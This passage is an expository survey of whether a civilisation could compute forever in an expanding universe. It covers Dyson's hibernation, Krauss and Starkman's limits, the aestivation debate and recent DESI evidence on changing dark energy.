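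Frautschi's scheme fails because the available power falls while the power needed for repairs rises. The civilisation lives on a framework of rods around its black hole, and the framework's mass grows as t^(1/3). Quantum tunnelling disorganises solid matter at a fixed rate, so the power needed for repairs grows in proportion to that mass. But larger black holes emit less power, and the supply falls as t^(−2/3). Each time the universe becomes ten times older, the ratio of power needed to power available rises tenfold. A computer that had to run at a constant speed would fail for the same reason, even if its total energy supply were infinite. Frautschi left open whether a form of life without solid parts, such as a dust cloud, could survive on the dwindling power.

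The universe would also have to stay flat and free of dark energy for a very long time. *A Dying Universe* explains that large density variations could eventually come into view and effectively close the universe. Even a vacuum energy 10⁻⁴⁰ times the present density of matter would make the expansion accelerate after about 10³⁰ years, long before a black hole as heavy as the Sun evaporates, which takes about 10⁶⁴ years.

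Another objection is to Frautschi's estimate of the maximum possible entropy, which assumes that all the matter in a region falls into one black hole. According to *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life* (2010), in recent times that black hole would be larger than the Hubble sphere, whose edge is where expansion reaches the speed of light, so the usual formulas may not apply. The towing scheme avoids this problem because its black holes grow only as t^(1/3), while the Hubble sphere grows as t.

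Frautschi considered one other endless source, positronium, in which an electron and a positron orbit each other and give off light as they spiral together. The light would spread evenly through space, so it would be hard to collect. In *Does Positronium Form in the Universe?*, Chiba and Sugiyama found that positronium wouldn't form in a universe with a cosmological constant.

### Work from uneven expansion

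The expansion of the universe might itself supply energy. *Mining Energy in an Expanding Universe* (1995) describes a thought experiment in which strings connect widely separated bodies and the expansion does work by pulling on the strings. It argues that this energy didn't previously exist in any identifiable form, and that energy isn't generally conserved on the scale of the universe. Unless the expansion accelerates, however, a string can bring each body to rest only once, so an endless supply would need an endless series of bodies and ever longer strings.

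In 2003 John Barrow and Sigbjørn Hervik proposed a way to use expansion without strings, in *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes*. Their proposal applies to open universes that expand slightly faster in one direction than in the others. According to Barrow and Tsagas, in *Structure and stability of the Lukash plane-wave spacetime*, one direction stretches in proportion to time, t, and the other two, on average, as t^r, where r is between 0 and 1. Gravitational waves and the curvature of space keep the expansion uneven, so the difference between the rates stays a fixed fraction of the average rate.

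As in Tipler's uneven collapse, light ends up hotter in some directions than in others. If r is 0.9 and light starts at the same temperature in every direction, then by the time the universe is ten times older, light moving in the slower-expanding directions is about 26% hotter than light moving in the faster one. This estimate ignores the bending of light's path. An ideal engine running between these two temperatures could turn about a fifth of the heat it absorbed into work.

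The total entropy S that such an engine could produce depends on two numbers. Its efficiency falls as t^(−γ), while δ measures how much more slowly the uneven pressure of the radiation fades than it would if expansion simply diluted it. Barrow and Hervik found that

S ∝ t^(δ−γ) if γ < δ, and S ∝ ln t if γ = δ.

The number of bits the engine can process is proportional to S, so that number is infinite if the engine's efficiency falls no faster than t^(−δ). With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, S doubles each time the universe becomes about a million times older. Barrow and Hervik argue that δ should be positive because entropy can't decrease, but they don't calculate its value.

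Any amount of unevenness in the expansion would be enough, as long as there is no cosmological constant or similar dark energy. A cosmological constant would smooth out the expansion too quickly, and *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) calculates that a civilisation could then perform at most about 5×10¹²² irreversible operations. Space must also be non-compact, meaning that it extends for ever instead of closing up on itself. A theorem in geometry shows that compact universes of this type must expand equally in all directions, which removes the temperature difference. Barrow and Hervik think that a different type of compact universe might still allow endless computation.

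The uneven expansion also has to survive small disturbances. Barrow and Tsagas found that even a little dust makes distortions of space grow if r is less than ½, so the expansion can't be too uneven. A flow of radiation relative to the expansion seemed a worse problem for an engine that runs on radiation, because Barrow and Hervik found in *The Future of Tilted Bianchi Universes* that such a flow made all universes of this type unstable. But a later analysis, described in *Future Asymptotic Behaviour of Tilted Bianchi models of type IV and VIIh*, found stable ones for radiation as well.

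### Whether the two results conflict

Vaas contrasts Barrow and Hervik's conclusion with Krauss and Starkman's, but the two papers start from different assumptions. Krauss and Starkman describe the expansion with a single scale factor, so light cools equally in every direction and their machines have no temperature difference between directions to use. Barrow and Hervik agree that simple ways of extracting energy fail in such a universe.

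Krauss and Starkman ask how much energy a civilisation can collect, while Barrow and Hervik count the entropy, S, produced in a region that expands with space. Each bit requires less heat as the universe cools, so the total heat is finite if S grows more slowly than the scale factor. Barrow and Hervik describe δ as small, so their engine would meet this condition. It would process infinite information on finite energy, as Dyson's society does, without the infinite supply that Krauss and Starkman rule out.

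The remaining disagreement is about whether a civilisation could build the engine. For the uneven expansion to be stable, the uneven pressure of the radiation must fall faster than 1/t², so an engine of fixed size would receive only finite energy and produce finite entropy. The engine would therefore have to expand with the universe for ever. If it had a fixed amount of matter, it would absorb only finitely many photons, as Krauss and Starkman argued of Dyson's society, unless it became much better at absorbing light as the wavelength grew. Barrow and Hervik assume that the efficiency falls slowly enough, but they don't design an engine that would achieve this. Adding matter to the engine as it expanded would bring back the problem of collecting that matter.

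## A universe with constant dark energy

Dyson's hibernating society and Barrow and Hervik's engine both need a universe without a cosmological constant, but astronomical evidence suggests that ours has one, or something very similar. If the density of dark energy never changes, expansion carries all but a finite amount of matter out of reach, and the horizon temperature sets a minimum energy for each erasure. Together, these limits on computation make the total number of erasures finite.

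### The matter within reach

Krauss and Starkman calculated how soon everything outside our local supercluster of galaxies would disappear from view. In about 150 billion years, expansion will have stretched the light from outside by a factor of more than 5,000, and it will stretch that light by another factor of 5,000 every 150 billion years after that. After a little more than two trillion years, even the most energetic gamma rays will have wavelengths longer than the diameter of the horizon.

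A civilisation could reach more matter by sending out probes before then. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a large supercluster contains about 3.3×10⁴⁷ kilograms. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach 6.3×10⁵⁰ kilograms, and probes at 99% of the speed of light could reach 2.3×10⁵². About 85% of this mass is dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, and less than 1% is stars.

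Distant colonies would eventually lose contact with home, so a civilisation that wanted to stay together would have to bring distant matter back. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that with the most efficient rockets physics allows, it could collect about 2,700 times the mass of its own supercluster. This amount would be about a hundred times smaller if the rockets couldn't use dark matter and thin gas as fuel. Krauss and Starkman mention the speculative possibility of getting round the limit by creating "baby universes" and moving information into them.

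### A temperature that never falls

The horizon temperature depends only on how fast the universe expands:

T = ħH/2πk

H is the expansion rate, the fraction by which distances grow each second, and is now about 2.3×10⁻¹⁸. In a universe of matter or radiation alone, H falls as 1/t. *Landauer erasure and horizon information in an expanding universe* (Vakili, 2026) shows that the minimum heat for erasing a bit at the horizon temperature would also fall as 1/t. With only a cosmological constant, both H and the minimum heat stay constant. Sandberg and colleagues' figure of 2.67×10⁻³⁰ kelvin for the horizon temperature appears to use today's expansion rate. As matter thins out, the rate should eventually settle about a sixth lower, and the temperature would be lower by the same fraction.

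A machine needs a refrigerator to stay below the horizon temperature, because its radiator absorbs the horizon radiation and warms up. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* points out that a refrigerator wouldn't reduce the total energy needed to erase information.

This rules out every hibernation schedule. Suppose that a society is awake for a fraction g of the time, at temperature T, and that each moment of consciousness produces Q bits of entropy. In Dyson's formulas, its subjective time u and total energy use E are

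u = (1/300) ∫ gT dt and E = (k ln 2)(Q/300) ∫ gT² dt.

If T never falls below the horizon temperature T_h, then T² is always at least T_h × T, and therefore

E ≥ (kT_h ln 2) × Q × u.

Infinite subjective time would require infinite energy, so the society can't meet Dyson's condition. The result doesn't depend on the fraction g, so longer sleep only delays the end. Simplifying the society would reduce Q, but Krauss and Starkman note that something with less than one bit of complexity is certainly not alive.

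The finite total is still enormous. At Dyson's value of 10³³ bits for humanity, each moment needs at least 2.6×10⁻²⁰ joules. The mass-energy of one kilogram could therefore power up to 3.5×10³⁶ moments, or about 10²⁹ years of subjective time at one moment per second.

Reversible computers don't escape the limit forever either. At a temperature that never falls, the energy barriers that prevent errors would have to keep rising, and a finite amount of matter can't provide ever-higher barriers.

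The horizon radiation never runs out, but a civilisation couldn't use it as an endless source of power, because an engine needs somewhere colder to send its waste heat and nothing would naturally stay colder than the radiation. Suppose a civilisation cools a block to half the horizon temperature. An ideal engine could take in two units of heat from the radiation, turn one into work and pass the other to the block. An ideal refrigerator would then need one unit of work to pump that heat out of the block, so the civilisation would gain nothing, and with real machines it would lose energy.

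Krauss and Starkman also object that horizon radiation has the energy and pressure of the cosmological constant, not those of ordinary radiation that a machine could collect. Extracting work from horizon radiation would mean taking energy from the vacuum, which is impossible if the density of dark energy never changes.

The radiation does solve one of Dyson's problems. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a society never loses thermal contact with surroundings that have a permanent temperature.

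### A limit on all future information processing

In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman calculated how many bits a civilisation could process in its entire future. They imagined a shell of self-replicating machines spreading at almost the speed of light. Wherever the machines found matter, they would build factories to turn it into radiation, perhaps by making tiny black holes that evaporated immediately, and beam the radiation home. Sending the matter itself would take more energy, because the expansion of the universe slows moving matter and the civilisation would have to keep pushing it.

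Let x be the present distance to some matter, as a fraction of the horizon distance c/H, which is about 14 billion light years at today's expansion rate. The machines can reach matter at any x below 1, but radiation can return only if x is less than ½. Expansion also stretches the radiation on its way home, so the fraction of its energy that arrives is

(1 − 2x)/(1 − x).

At x = 0.1, 89% arrives. At x = 0.4 only a third does, and at x = ½ nothing does.

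Krauss and Starkman added up the energy from all distances and found that the civilisation could collect 1/64 of the energy of the matter now inside the horizon. This is about 3.5×10⁶⁷ joules, roughly the mass-energy of all the ordinary matter in that region. Dividing this energy by kT ln 2 at the horizon temperature gives a limit of 1.35×10¹²⁰ bits.

Krauss and Starkman's sum seems to count the thinning of matter twice. It multiplies the mass in each shell of space by (1 − x)³ because the density falls before the machines arrive, but a shell that expands with the universe keeps all its matter. Without that factor, the civilisation could collect about 1/22 of the energy, and the limit would be nearly three times higher. They also say that a more realistic expansion history would roughly double the energy. The total would still be finite with either change.

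The machines could instead compute wherever they found matter and send home only the results. No energy would be lost on the journey, but each machine would have to finish before it lost contact with home. It would have about 31 billion years at x = 0.1 and less than 6 billion at x = 0.4. Krauss and Starkman assumed that the machines ran at the Margolus–Levitin limit and processed one bit per operation, and estimated that the machines would process in total about a sixth of the information that the civilisation could process at home, where it has unlimited time.

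The limit is well below the entropy of the horizon, which is proportional to the horizon's area. *Emergent biological principles and the computational properties of the universe* puts this entropy at about 10¹²² bits and treats it as the most information that a universe with a cosmological constant can contain. *A technological capability scale* gives a similar number, a maximum of 5×10¹²² irreversible operations.

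A result from Vakili explains the gap. Multiplying the horizon's entropy in bits by the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at the horizon temperature gives the total energy inside the horizon. A civilisation would therefore need all that energy, including the dark energy, to erase as many bits as the horizon's entropy. But matter makes up only about 30% of the energy, and in Krauss and Starkman's calculation only 1/64 of the matter's energy reaches the civilisation. Their limit is therefore about 1/213 of the horizon entropy. Vakili warns that the equality follows directly from the definitions and doesn't show that a horizon can work as a memory.

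Krauss and Starkman's limit applies to processing that dissipates energy, so it doesn't directly limit the number of reversible steps. But if a universe can contain only 10¹²² bits, even a perfect reversible computer would eventually run out of new states and repeat itself. With 3.5×10⁶⁷ joules, the Margolus–Levitin limit would also cap its speed at about 10¹⁰¹ steps a second.

Exponential growth would soon reach the limit. Krauss and Starkman calculate that Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every 18 months to two years, can't continue for more than 600 years. That is 400 doublings of 18 months each, starting from a single bit.

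### The universe's computation so far

Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, made a similar estimate for the past. He calculated how many operations the universe could have performed since the Big Bang if all its matter had been one computer. A system with energy E can perform roughly E/ħ operations a second. If the universe has age t and density ρ, light has had time to cross a region of volume about c³t³, whose matter has an energy of about ρc² × c³t³. Over the age of the universe, the number of operations is therefore about

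ρc⁵t⁴/ħ ≈ 10¹²⁰.

Lloyd used a density of 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre and an age, t, of 10 billion years, and ignored factors of ten or so. The universe is close to the density at which its expansion just balances its gravity, about 1/Gt². Putting this density into the formula simplifies the answer to (t/t_P)², where t_P is the Planck time.

The same matter could store about 10⁹⁰ bits if it all turned into radiation, or perhaps 10¹²⁰ if gravity can store information too. Lloyd estimated, deliberately generously, that the world's computers performed about 10³¹ operations in the two years before he wrote. If that total doubled every 18 months, it would reach Krauss and Starkman's limit in about 440 years.

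The past and future totals are both around 10¹²⁰, but Lloyd counts operations, which need not dissipate any energy, while Krauss and Starkman count bits, each of which does. The totals are similar because each is roughly c⁵/Għ multiplied by the square of a time. Lloyd's time is the age of the universe and Krauss and Starkman's is 1/H, which happen to be nearly equal today.

*A Computational Anthropic Principle* (2010) points out that Lloyd assumed a universe dominated by matter rather than by a cosmological constant. In Lloyd's universe, more matter keeps coming into view, and the total number of operations grows as t² without limit. A cosmological constant stops this growth because the region that can ever affect an observer no longer gains matter.

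### The case for waiting

If a civilisation releases its waste heat into today's sky, at 2.7 kelvin, erasing one bit takes at least 2.6×10⁻²³ joules. If it could convert all 9×10¹⁶ joules of a kilogram's mass-energy into work, it could erase at most about 3.5×10³⁹ bits. At the horizon temperature, it could erase up to about 3.5×10⁶⁹ bits, 10³⁰ times as many.

Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilisation trying to maximise computation should gather resources now and sleep until the universe is colder. They call this aestivation, the word for animals sleeping through a hot season. They estimate that the Earth's mass-energy alone would eventually power more computation than the mass-energy of the whole observable universe could today.

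They offer this as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large and old universe. Advanced civilisations might already control much of it but be asleep. These civilisations could let the stars burn, because a typical star radiates only about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime, but they should try to prevent larger losses. The hypothesis therefore predicts that processes that waste matter will be unusually weak.

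In practice, a civilisation couldn't get the full factor of 10³⁰, because its waste heat would keep it warmer than the sky. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation the size of a supercluster, with a radius of 50 megaparsecs (about 160 million light years). If it used one watt, it would stay at 2.8×10⁻¹¹ kelvin, ten billion billion times the horizon temperature. For a fixed store of energy, the number of erasures rises only as the fourth root of the time taken to use it, so ten times as many erasures take 10,000 times as long.

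| Temperature (kelvin) | Power (watts) | Time to use up the store (years) | Erasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6×10⁻⁶ | 5.7×10²¹ | 10³³ | 10⁹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10¹⁰ | 5.7×10⁴⁴ | 10⁹³ |
| About 10⁻³⁰ | About 10⁻⁷⁵ | About 10¹³⁰ | 10¹¹⁵ |

Sandberg and colleagues give 10⁸⁰ erasures for the first case, but the power and temperature they use imply about 10⁹⁰. They consider the second case the most realistic. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, quantum tunnelling causes more errors than heat does, so further cooling does less to prevent them. The sky will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years.

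The third case is probably impossible. Even under Sandberg and colleagues' assumptions, the civilisation would pause for 100 quadrillion years after each erasure. Heat radiation at 10⁻³⁰ kelvin would also have a wavelength several times the distance to the horizon. Krauss and Starkman objected to Dyson's radiator because a body much smaller than the wavelength can hardly radiate.

### Why a civilisation need not sleep

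Bennett and colleagues replied that a civilisation loses nothing by starting now. To find the flaw in the argument for waiting, they modelled a computer that writes its random errors on a memory tape. An erasing machine clears the tape using work from a store of energy, and passes the tape's entropy to a bath of unlimited size, which represents the background radiation and cools over time. The store can supply a great deal of work but can't absorb any entropy.

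In this model, Sandberg and colleagues are right that a civilisation can clear more bits with its store if it waits for the bath to cool, because all the entropy has to go into the bath.

Bennett and colleagues object that real stores can absorb entropy. Suppose there are two one-kilogram blocks of iron, one at 300 kelvin and the other at 900, each with a constant heat capacity of 450 joules per kelvin. An ideal engine running between them can power the erasing machine, which passes the tape's entropy to the cooler block. By the time both blocks reach 600 kelvin and the engine stops, the machine has erased about 1.35×10²⁵ bits. The temperature of the sky doesn't affect this number, because no heat leaves the pair of blocks.

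The civilisation can then use the difference between the warm blocks and the sky. If the blocks have a combined heat capacity C and temperature T_R, and the sky has temperature T, Bennett and colleagues show that the number of erasures is at most

N = (C/(k ln 2)) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)).

For the two blocks, N is about 2×10²⁸ today and 2×10⁵⁸ at the horizon temperature, so waiting increases N in this second stage. The earlier erasures didn't reduce this later gain. If the civilisation had left the blocks at 300 and 900 kelvin and later used the cold sky as the heat sink for both, the formula would give exactly the same total as erasing in two stages.

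Impatience in the second stage would reduce the number of bits the civilisation could erase. Suppose it runs its engine until the blocks are as cold as today's sky, and again each time the sky cools a little. The number of bits erased in each later round is proportional to the square of the temperature drop. Halving the drop doubles the number of rounds but quarters the gain from each, so as the drops get smaller, the total from all the later rounds shrinks towards zero and the civilisation would get almost nothing beyond its first 2×10²⁸ erasures.

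Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting helps only if the civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and that matter has come to equilibrium, with no temperature differences or other negentropy left. Until it controls all that matter, it can use spare matter to build insulated containers that trap some of the background radiation. As the sky cools, temperature differences between the containers and its other stores can power more erasures. The entropy goes into radiation that the civilisation still controls, so it can recover the full benefit later. A cooling sky therefore gives it a reason to take over more of the universe rather than wait.

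The two papers disagree more about the present than about the distant future. In the iron example, almost all the erasures still come from waiting. Bennett and colleagues accept this once the blocks have reached equilibrium, but deny that it gives a civilisation any reason to be idle now, when the universe is full of stars and other matter far from equilibrium. Under their argument, the hypothesis no longer explains the Fermi paradox, because civilisations that were collecting and using negentropy should be visible.

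Their model is also idealised. It treats the background radiation as an unlimited bath, but only a finite number of photons may be within reach, which they say could undermine both sides' arguments. They leave open how well a civilisation could insulate its stores, and whether waiting would still be beneficial in a more realistic model of the universe.

### Objections to the reply

Sandberg and colleagues don't seem to have published an answer. They had confirmed by e-mail that Bennett and colleagues' summary of their argument was fair. In his own summary, *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson adds that running computers slowly saves negentropy, but that this is a reason to start as soon as possible. He also thinks a civilisation would have to stay active to watch for attacks.

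A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias objected that no store is perfectly insulated. If a civilisation puts entropy into a warm store today, some of the heat will leak into today's relatively warm sky, and the civilisation will lose the benefit of waiting. This is a fair objection to using the iron blocks early, because they would have to stay warm, at 600 kelvin, for hundreds of billions of years. Cold matter kept for its mass-energy would leak far less. But the same reader pointed out that starlight is escaping now and that nobody could plausibly recover it later, which is a reason to be active today.

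Sandberg and colleagues mention that a black hole could serve as a cold place to put waste heat. A black hole as heavy as a billion Suns has a temperature of about 6×10⁻¹⁷ kelvin, so in principle, erasing a bit today would take about 4×10¹⁶ times less energy if the waste heat went into the black hole instead of the sky. A civilisation near such a black hole could therefore get much of the benefit of a colder sky without waiting for it. The sky won't become colder than the black hole for about 520 billion years.

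### Negentropy as the scarce resource

One bit of negentropy always erases one bit, but a kilogram has no fixed amount of negentropy, so it can power 10³⁰ times as many erasures in the far future as it can today. Its negentropy depends on how much entropy its energy could have, which depends on how far the energy can spread. In Lloyd's one-litre computer, a kilogram turned into radiation held 2.1×10³¹ bits. In a sphere with a radius of 8 million kilometres, the same radiation would cool to 2.7 kelvin and could hold about 4.6×10³⁹ bits. With such a container, a civilisation could perform as many erasures without releasing any heat as it could by radiating heat into today's sky.

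A cosmological constant limits this spreading. Krauss and Starkman also derived their limit by calculating the maximum entropy that the collected energy could have at the horizon temperature, and again got 1.35×10¹²⁰ bits. The limit therefore applies to negentropy as well as energy. When the civilisation reached it, the energy would still exist as heat at the horizon temperature, but the civilisation couldn't erase another bit.

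*Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021) counts two sources of negentropy besides energy: the order within a system and the correlations between systems, such as two memories with identical random contents. These sources are equivalent to very little energy, about 3 microjoules for 10¹⁵ bits of negentropy at room temperature.

Sandberg and colleagues recognise that a civilisation could erase information by using up other ordered systems, such as a collection of particles with aligned spins, instead of energy. They argue that creating such order would take work unless the civilisation found it ready-made. Bennett and colleagues reply that the universe already contains vast amounts of ready-made negentropy, much of it in ordinary temperature differences, such as that between a star and the space around it.

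## A universe whose dark energy changes

The limits on computation in a universe with a cosmological constant depend on dark energy keeping a constant density forever. If its density falls, even slowly, the horizon temperature falls too. In 2002 Freese and Kinney calculated how fast that temperature would have to fall for Dyson's hibernating society to survive, and found that many kinds of changing dark energy would allow infinite computation on finite energy.

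### How quickly the horizon cools

Cosmologists classify dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. Matter has a w of 0, radiation 1/3 and a cosmological constant exactly −1. Dark energy with w below −1/3 can accelerate the expansion. Its density is proportional to 1/a^(3(1+w)), where a is the scale factor, so as the universe expands, the density falls if w is above −1 and rises if w is below −1.

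Once dark energy dominates, the expansion rate H obeys

dH/dt = −(3/2)(1 + w)H².

If w is −1, the right side is zero and H never changes. If w has any higher constant value, the solution is H = 2/(3(1 + w)t), and the horizon temperature, which is proportional to H, falls as 1/t. If w is −0.9, the temperature would take roughly 100 billion years to halve and another 200 billion to halve again.

In Dyson's scheme, the society's temperature and the share of time it spends awake both fall as t^(−p), where p is more than 1/3 and at most 1/2. The society can't become colder than its surroundings, but a horizon whose temperature falls as 1/t cools faster than the society does, so the society can meet Dyson's condition. Freese and Kinney reach the same conclusion for Cardassian expansion, a modified theory of gravity in which matter alone makes the expansion accelerate.

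They also considered quintessence, a form of dark energy whose w can change. Quintessence is a field with a value φ that drifts slowly, like a ball rolling down a hill against friction, with the expansion of the universe providing the friction. Suppose the field's energy density is proportional to φⁿ and n is negative, so that the hill gets flatter but never reaches the bottom. Since H² is proportional to the energy density, H is proportional to φ^(n/2). The field's speed is proportional to the slope of the hill divided by H, so

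dφ/dt ∝ φ^(n−1)/φ^(n/2) = φ^(n/2−1), which gives φ ∝ t^(2/(4−n)).

Writing m for −n, the horizon temperature therefore falls as

T ∝ H ∝ t^(−m/(4+m)).

Dyson's society needs a p of more than 1/3, so m/(4 + m) must also be more than 1/3, which requires m to be above 2, or n to be below −2. The horizon temperature falls fast enough if n is −4, as t^(−1/2), but too slowly if n is −1, as t^(−1/5).

This threshold depends on Freese and Kinney's assumption that the share of time awake falls in proportion to temperature. A society that slept more could survive even if n were −1. Suppose its temperature fell as t^(−0.15), slightly more slowly than the horizon's, and its share of time awake fell as t^(−0.8). Its subjective time would grow without limit, as t^0.05, while its total energy use, the integral of t^(−1.1), would be finite. Similar schedules work for any negative n, although subjective time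 grows extremely slowly when n is close to zero.

### What stays finite

Even when Dyson's condition holds, the society can reach only a finite amount of matter if the expansion keeps accelerating. The distance to the horizon grows, but other galaxies recede faster. If dark energy were the only influence on the expansion, probes could reach about 18% further with w = −0.9 than with a cosmological constant, and so reach about 60% more matter.

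The society's digital memory would therefore be finite too. Freese and Kinney conclude that life may be immortal but "any individual is doomed to mortality". Their argument doesn't rule out a memory that grows as its matter spreads out, as in Dyson's dust cloud. Such a cloud expands only as fast as it cools, so if it cools more slowly than the horizon does, it always has room to grow.

### Evidence that dark energy is changing

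The best evidence about w comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe left pairs of galaxies slightly more likely to be about 480 million light years apart, allowing for expansion since then. Astronomers use this separation as a ruler. They measure how large it appears at different distances from us to work out how fast the universe was expanding at different times.

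Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *DESI DR2 Results II*, used more than 14 million galaxies and quasars from DESI's first three years. They described changing dark energy with the formula

w = w₀ + w_a(1 − a),

where a is 1 today. A cosmological constant has a w₀ of −1 and a w_a of 0. DESI's measurements alone fit a cosmological constant well, but they imply that matter makes up 29.8% of the universe's energy, while the cosmic background radiation implies 31.7%. Supernovae, exploding stars that astronomers use to measure distances, imply a higher share still. Changing dark energy lets all three kinds of data fit the same history of expansion.

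The strength of this evidence depends on which supernova sample is used. If dark energy were constant and the error estimates were correct, chance would produce at least a 3σ preference for changing dark energy about once in 370 tries. Physicists usually require 5σ, or about one in 1.7 million, before they claim a discovery.

| Supernova sample added to DESI and background-radiation data | 2025 result | Revised result (2026) |
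|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1σ | 2.7σ |
| Pantheon+ | 2.8σ | 3.2σ |
| Union3 | 3.8σ | 3.4σ |
| Dark Energy Survey | 4.2σ | 3.2σ |
| Unite (Pantheon+ and Dark Energy Survey combined) | | 3.3σ |

In *Supernovae Unite*, Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026) produced the combined sample of 2,884 likely supernovae. Their best estimates are w₀ = −0.86 and w_a = −0.60, so w is now above −1 and rising.

### Doubts about the evidence

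To detect changes in dark energy with supernovae, astronomers mainly compare nearby explosions with distant ones, but no survey has yet observed large numbers of both in the same way. The original Dark Energy Survey sample had 1,635 supernovae from its own programme but took 194 nearby ones from older programmes, so a small difference in calibration could look like a change in dark energy. When astronomers recalibrated this sample and corrected an approximation for dust, the significance of the evidence for changing dark energy dropped from 4.2σ to 3.2σ, even though the result from the supernovae alone barely changed.

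The other two samples changed because astronomers re-estimated the masses of the galaxies containing the supernovae, which are related to the supernovae's brightness. The new estimates raised the significance with Pantheon+ and lowered it with Union3. The three samples now agree much better, so the conclusion no longer depends heavily on which one astronomers choose.

The strength of the evidence for changing dark energy still depends on the choice of model. In *Study of dynamical dark energy*, Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried five formulas for how w changes and got results from 2.1σ to 3.7σ, depending on the formula and the supernova data. Camilleri and colleagues found only a weak preference for changing dark energy when they used a Bayesian comparison, which penalises a model for extra flexibility.

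The best-fitting histories also have w below −1 in the past, which would mean the density of dark energy once rose as space expanded. A single field of the usual kind can't easily take w from below −1 to above it. Abdul Karim and colleagues note that more complicated theories can, and that models in which w never goes below −1 fit the data less well. They also considered whether an error in DESI's ruler could explain the result, but the error would have to be six to ten times larger than their tests allow.

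The newest DESI analysis slightly weakens the case for changing dark energy. In *DESI DR2 Results IV*, Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) used the light that hydrogen gas absorbs from distant quasars to measure the expansion when the universe was about three-tenths of its present size. Their result agrees with a cosmological constant and is about 2σ from what the best model of changing dark energy predicted. When this measurement is combined with newer background-radiation data, the preference for changing dark energy is 2.7σ without supernova data and 3.2σ with it.

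*TDCOSMO 2026* (Wong, 2026) added quasars whose light reaches us along several paths because a galaxy's gravity bends it. The combined data disfavour a w of −1 by 2.3σ to 2.5σ but don't clearly show that w is changing. These 2026 results aren't independent confirmations, because they all reuse DESI's data and most also reuse the Dark Energy Survey's supernovae.

Astronomers disagree about how much weight to give this evidence. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, told Schilling that she was "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected (*Dark energy could be fading*, 2026). Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the Dark Energy Survey's final results also don't quite fit the standard model. In 2025 a team at Yonsei University in Seoul went further and suggested that the expansion wasn't accelerating at all, but Mapping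 Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) calls this a false alarm.

At about 3σ, the evidence is strong enough to make a cosmological constant less certain, but too weak to rule it out.

### Why past measurements can't settle the question

Even a 5σ result wouldn't show that infinite computation is possible, because the formula for w describes the past and gives absurd results for the distant future. With Camilleri and colleagues' values, w would be about −0.3 when the universe had doubled in size and 4.5 when it was ten times larger. The second value is far higher than that of any known form of matter or energy.

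A physical theory of dark energy would give a more sensible forecast, but the forecast could depend on a number too small to measure. Suppose most of today's dark energy fades as matter does and leaves behind a small constant. Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, show that the expansion rate then follows

dH/dt = −(3/2)(H² − λ),

where H is measured in units of today's rate and λ is the leftover constant as a fraction of today's total energy density. If λ is positive, H settles at √λ and the horizon temperature stops falling. If λ is zero, H approaches zero for ever. If λ is negative, H passes through zero and the universe starts to collapse.

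If λ is one millionth, the horizon temperature would eventually settle at about a thousandth of its present value. A joule could then erase about a thousand times as many bits as at today's horizon temperature, but still only a finite number. Now suppose λ is minus one millionth. *Dark Energy and the Fate of the Universe* points out that adding a tiny negative constant to a workable model of dark energy leaves the model consistent with observations. In its example, a constant of this size would end the expansion after roughly 30 trillion years.

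Neither constant would have a measurable effect today. Infinite computation would require λ to be exactly zero, which no measurement with a margin of error can establish. Only a well-tested theory that explained why λ must be zero could give good reason to expect an infinite future.

### If dark energy fades away

If λ is zero and dark energy fades quickly enough, the expansion will eventually stop accelerating. There would then be no permanent horizon, and galaxies that now seem permanently out of reach would become reachable. There would also be no minimum temperature, so Dyson's original schedule would work again. Vaas mentions a more speculative possibility, in which the decaying field creates new matter and life begins again.

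This is the best future for computation, because a society could meet Dyson's condition and the horizon would no longer limit its memory. The practical problems of alarm clocks, lasting materials and collecting distant matter would remain.

### If the universe collapses

Luu and colleagues think collapse is more likely. Their model combines a negative cosmological constant with a field made of extraordinarily light axions, which are hypothetical particles. In units of today's total energy density, the field contributes 2.33 and the constant −1.61, for a dark energy total of 0.72. The expansion used to hold the field almost constant, but the field has begun to change and lose energy. Once it has lost enough, the negative constant will stop the expansion.

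In the best fit by Luu and colleagues, the universe reaches 1.69 times its present size in about 11 billion years and collapses about 20 billion years from now, at an age of 33 billion years. These dates are very uncertain. Using average values from the fit instead of the best ones gives a lifespan of 40 billion years, and the data also allow a cosmological constant of zero, which would mean no collapse. Luu and colleagues based their case partly on the 4.2σ result, which has since fallen to 3.2σ. In their favour, theorists find it much easier to construct universes with a negative constant than with a positive one in string theory.

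Forecasts like this depend heavily on the model. *Supergravity, Dark Energy and the Fate of the Universe* (2002) predicted that a universe described by similar axion models would collapse within 10 to 20 billion years. Four years later, Vaas reported that measurements ruled out a collapse for at least 25 billion years. Luu and colleagues' best fit now puts the collapse sooner than that.

A collapse in 20 billion years would drastically reduce the total amount of computation. The background temperature would be about 1.6 kelvin when the universe reached its largest size. A civilisation that released its waste heat into the sky could get at most about 70% more erasures from each joule by waiting for the sky to cool. In a universe with a cosmological constant, the gain would be a factor of 10³⁰. At the Margolus–Levitin limit, each joule the civilisation held could support at most about 2×10⁵¹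 steps before the collapse.

Vaas doubts that Tipler's scheme would work in a collapse driven by dark energy. If dark energy is a uniform property of space, nobody could move it around to make the collapse uneven. Some theories predict that a new expansion follows each collapse. There might then be infinitely many civilisations, but a computation could continue into the next cycle only if its records survived the collapse, and he thinks they probably wouldn't.

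### If the acceleration keeps growing

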